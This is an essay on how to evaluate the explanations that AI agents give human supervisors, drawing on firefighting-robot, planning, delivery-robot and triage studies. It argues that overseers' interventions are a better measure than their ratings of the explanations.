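An explanation can be accurate and still give a bad reason for a decision. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) describes a simulated firefighting robot that passes morally sensitive decisions to a person. In one sample message, the robot asks her to decide because the sensitivity score is above the limit. The message adds that the score is above the limit in 30.77% of cases when the victim is far from the fire and the temperature is this high. The robot would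 therefore usually decide by itself under those conditions, so the added sentence is a better argument for letting the robot decide than for asking her.

### Removing the stated reason

An engineer can test a reason by removing it from the case and running the decision again. If the decision stays the same, the reason was not necessary. The robot is a convenient example because Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) give its formulas in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They derived the formulas from a survey of 54 people, using features that expert firefighters considered important.

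For the decision whether to send a firefighter in to rescue a victim, the robot starts with 6.47 and makes up to three subtractions:

- 0.05 for each minute that the building can still burn before it collapses
- 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit
- 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

In one version, the robot hands the decision to a person if the score is above 3.5. Suppose the building can burn for another 40 minutes, the temperature is above the limit, and the victim is close to the fire. The score is 6.47 − 2.00 − 0.48 = 3.99, so the person decides. The engineer then changes one fact at a time.

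| Change to the case | Score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | The person |
| The temperature is below the limit | 2.08 | The robot |
| The building can burn for 100 minutes | 0.99 | The robot |
| The victim is far from the fire | 4.47 | The person |

The plausible explanation "You decide because the victim is close to the fire" fails the test because closeness lowers the score. "You decide because it is too hot" passes but is incomplete, since the robot would decide despite the heat if the building could burn for 100 minutes. A better explanation is "You decide because it is too hot and the building may collapse in 40 minutes."

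The result depends on what the engineer puts in place of the removed fact. With 45 minutes, the score is 3.74 and the person still decides, but with 50 minutes, it is 3.49 and the robot decides. She should try several values and could report the smallest change that reverses the decision.

Removing one reason at a time can also miss a real cause. Another of the robot's formulas is used when it must choose whether to put out a fire or evacuate the victims first. When smoke spreads fast, the score is 2.20, plus 0.31 for each victim, plus 1.73 if nobody has found the source of the fire. With five victims and an unknown source, the score is 5.48. Finding the source would lower it to 3.75, and having only one victim would lower it to 4.24, but the person would still decide in either case. Changing both would lower it to 2.51, and the robot would decide. Engineers who removed only one reason at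 a time might conclude that neither mattered, although either was enough to give the person the decision. They should therefore also test removing reasons together.

None of these replays tests whether the formula is a good guide to moral sensitivity, so an explanation can pass them all even if the robot hands over the wrong decisions.

### Whether people find better trade-offs

The most direct test of whether explanations help is to compare people who receive them with people who don't. Eifler and Hoffmann tried this in 2020 with six planning researchers, too few for a firm conclusion. In 2022 Eifler and colleagues published a larger comparison, with 100 online participants for each of three planning tasks. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes an earlier version with 40 people per task, which also favoured explanations overall.

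Participants chose which wishes a plan had to fulfil. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned £5, plus up to £2.50 for a high total. Half the participants could ask why a plan left out a particular wish, and the program listed the wishes that conflicted with it. The others had to find the conflicts by trying different combinations.

| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Did people with explanations score higher? |
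|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Yes, throughout the 30 minutes |
| Package delivery | 15 | 37 | Yes, from about 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

The explanations helped with two tasks but not clearly with the rover task, which had the most conflicts. Experience may explain part of this, because people who had already used the tool for another task did better with the rover than newcomers. Among these experienced users, those with explanations did better throughout, but the difference was not statistically significant.

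The comparison may also slightly favour explanations. Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but they could not apply the same filter to the group without explanations. If unmotivated people were less likely to ask, more of them remained in the group without explanations.

Fouilhé and colleagues then tested whether it matters how people receive these explanations. In their study, 131 people planned a larger family afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts, and had 15 minutes to collect as many points as possible. Sixty-six of the participants could type questions and get answers from a language model. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and got templated answers.

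| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference of 0.3 points is not statistically significant. Given how much individual scores varied, the true difference could plausibly range from 1.8 points in favour of the language model to 1.2 points against it. The language-model group asked half as many questions, but one typed question could cover many goals, so on average their questions triggered about 42 queries to the planning software. They received more computed information but did not clearly plan better, yet they gave their interface significantly higher ratings for helpfulness.

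In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversational interface helps people more when they use it a lot. It could also mean that motivated people both asked more and planned better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning how many questions each person may ask.

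### Whether people notice a plan that is wrong for them

Overseers more often have to accept or reject a plan than make one. Sukkerd and colleagues tested 99 people on this kind of judgment, using a robot that delivers packages in an office building. Each person received a list of prices that represented her priorities, such as $1 for each second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available under those prices. The route was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities.

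Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half of the participants also saw one to three alternative routes, with the robot's reason for rejecting each. These explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect, because odds grow faster than probabilities. The paper's statistical model implies the following chances of a correct judgement for a typical person and question:

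| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's route fits her priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The robot's route does not fit | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at recognising a bad route. With explanations, they did much better but would still accept one bad route in four. Explanations also raised people's confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. However, people were about as confident when judging bad routes as good ones, so a supervisor's confidence is little help in deciding which approvals to recheck.

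This is the strongest evidence that explaining a trade-off can help someone oversee an agent, but it doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. People could use a calculator, so they could have worked out the price of each alternative and ignored the robot's reasons. A third group that saw the alternatives without the reasons would have shown whether the reasons helped. Real overseers also rarely know exactly what price to put on each of their priorities.

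### Supervising decisions about lives

People have time for arithmetic when they oversee office deliveries, but not in an emergency. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated pandemic in which seven health professionals had to send each of 16 patients per round to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients could get worse while they waited.

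The professionals worked with an agent in three rounds. In the first, it only gave advice. In the second, it divided the patients between itself and the professional, who could change the allocation. In the third, it made every decision, using priorities the professional had set in a questionnaire. The agent offered explanations in every round, but most of the professionals seldom used them. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Afterwards, all seven said the explanations were useful.

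Professionals most often opened an explanation because the agent had disagreed with their first judgement. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the agent and the professional make the same mistake, they agree, and the professional is less likely to read the explanation that might have exposed it.

A later triage experiment by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared similar arrangements. People felt more engaged, had more control and followed the ethical guidelines better when the agent advised them or took over some patients than when it handled every patient. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that following the guidelines is only weak evidence of control, because a team can follow them by coincidence. The experiment compared ways of dividing the work, so it can't show what explanations contributed.

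Verhagen and colleagues did separate the two. In their firefighting simulation, 72 people each worked with two robots. One robot handed over decisions with a sensitivity score above 3.5, and the other handed over only those above 5.0. Participants could take any decision away from a robot or give one back. A third of them saw only the score, a third also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

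People who saw consequences took decisions away from the robots more often. With the more autonomous robot, they did this increasingly when the score was above 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such rise. Survey participants had become uncomfortable with letting an agent decide at roughly the same score. Seeing the consequences therefore seems to have directed people's attention to the right decisions, although the overall effect was small.

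The study does not show that these people made better decisions, because most participants rescued every victim whichever explanation they saw. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand, using their knowledge of the tasks, whereas a real robot would have to compute them.

Another result suggests that people can fail to notice how an agent behaves. The less autonomous robot left 71% of the decisions to participants and the more autonomous one left them 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed a difference.

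### When people accept a wrong decision

Overreliance means accepting an agent's decision when it is wrong, and the triage study suggests how it can happen. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many professionals took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best." But van der Waa and colleagues had built the advice from the answers of ten people who were not medical experts. A single line about where the advice came from might have prevented this mistake, though seven interviews are too few to show how common it is.

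Explanations can increase overreliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make their final answers more accurate.

Whether an explanation helps depends largely on how easily people can check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to decide which exit a maze led to. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following a line is much quicker than solving the maze, but not in easy ones. This finding also fits the robot deliveries, where people could check a rejected route with a calculator.

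The supervisor who has to approve crossing the solid line could check a time-stamped picture of the lorry's cab more easily than a written claim that the lorry is parked.

### Why ratings are a poor measure

Many studies ask people whether they liked, understood or trusted an explanation, because this is cheap and quick. As with the takeover requests, the answers can be poor predictors of performance. People rated the explanations for the Mars rover task about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, about the same as for the two tasks where explanations measurably helped.

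In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) relied mainly on people's own ratings of understanding and trust. They showed 100 people several explanations of a robot's route. One listed every move, and a shorter one named only the moves that affected the result. People rated the full list higher for understanding and trust, although neither version contained reasons. Chen and colleagues suspect that the longer list merely looked better supported. Nobody had to predict the robot's next move or recognise a bad route, so we can't tell from the ratings who understood the robot.

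Trust ratings are also hard to interpret because a fall in trust can be justified, as with the takeover at the roadworks. In the firefighting study, the explanation of consequences changed what people did without significantly changing how much they trusted the robots, so a trust questionnaire would have missed its main effect. Pandeva compared two other explanations with 40 people in the same simulation and found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or how often people overruled the robot. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

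Ratings still help engineers find out why an explanation failed. If supervisors say they never had time to read it, the engineers know to shorten it.

### Counting interventions

A better evaluation would count what overseers do when the agent is right and when it is wrong. Verhagen and colleagues came close to this by recording whether people took over too many decisions or too few. However, their measure covers only who made a decision, and an overseer can take over a decision and then make it badly. The following version also counts the result:

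- A correct intervention replaces a wrong decision with an acceptable one before the deadline.
- A missed intervention leaves a wrong decision in place, replaces it with another wrong one, or comes too late.
- A needless intervention overrules an acceptable decision.

Researchers also record how long each person takes. Before the experiment, they have to settle which decisions count as wrong. They can check beliefs against the facts, but they need a standard to judge a ranking of goals, such as the VODD or, as in Sukkerd and colleagues' study, a participant's stated priorities. Cases that independent judges can't agree on belong in a separate group, because counting them as errors would penalise people for a reasonable opinion.

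In a hypothetical test, three groups of supervisors each handle 200 conflicts, and the agent is wrong in 40 of them. The first group sees only the options. The second also sees a short reason for the agent's recommendation. The third sees what each option would sacrifice and the evidence for the main belief.

| | Options only | With a short reason | With sacrifices and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
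| Correct interventions (out of 40) | 18 | 14 | 30 |
| Missed interventions (out of 40) | 22 | 26 | 10 |
| Needless interventions (out of 160) | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Acceptable results overall | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| Average time per decision | 20 seconds | 22 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The short reason scored highest on satisfaction and on the overall percentage, but the supervisors who saw it accepted 26 of the 40 wrong decisions. They got a high percentage by agreeing with the agent nearly every time, which works well when the agent is usually right, so a good average can conceal overreliance.

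Which explanation is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed intervention is ten times as bad as a needless one, the weighted total of mistakes is 26 × 10 + 4 = 264 for the short reason and 10 × 10 + 32 = 132 for the explanation with sacrifices. The totals are equal when a missed intervention is 1.75 times as bad. A car hitting a cyclist is much worse than a needless intervention making a passenger two minutes late, so the explanation with sacrifices is clearly better for conflicts that put people at risk.

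If all the decisions were independent, a difference of 18 correct interventions to 14 could easily be due to chance, while 30 to 18 probably would not be. But decisions by the same supervisor are not independent, so a real study would need more people than these counts suggest.

The result can also change when errors are rare. Suppose the agent is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 conflicts and the supervisors react at the same rates as before. With the short reason, they would correct 3.5 wrong decisions on average and intervene needlessly 25 times. With sacrifices and evidence, they would correct 7.5 and intervene needlessly 198 times. The longer explanation is then better only if missing a wrong decision is more than about 43 times as bad as intervening needlessly. Supervisors may also pay less attention when they hardly ever find an error. Experiments need many wrong decisions to produce a clear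 result, so researchers have to recalculate that result for the error rate in actual use and also test some supervisors at that rate.

Reading time matters even when no single decision seems urgent. In the earlier queueing example, cars waited four minutes on average when a supervisor received 20 requests an hour. If the longer explanation adds 15 seconds to the two minutes she needs for each request, the average wait rises to almost seven minutes. Some cars will miss their deadlines because she was reading about other cars, and evaluators have to count those as missed interventions too. A test in which each supervisor handles one conflict at a time, with no others waiting, would not reveal them.
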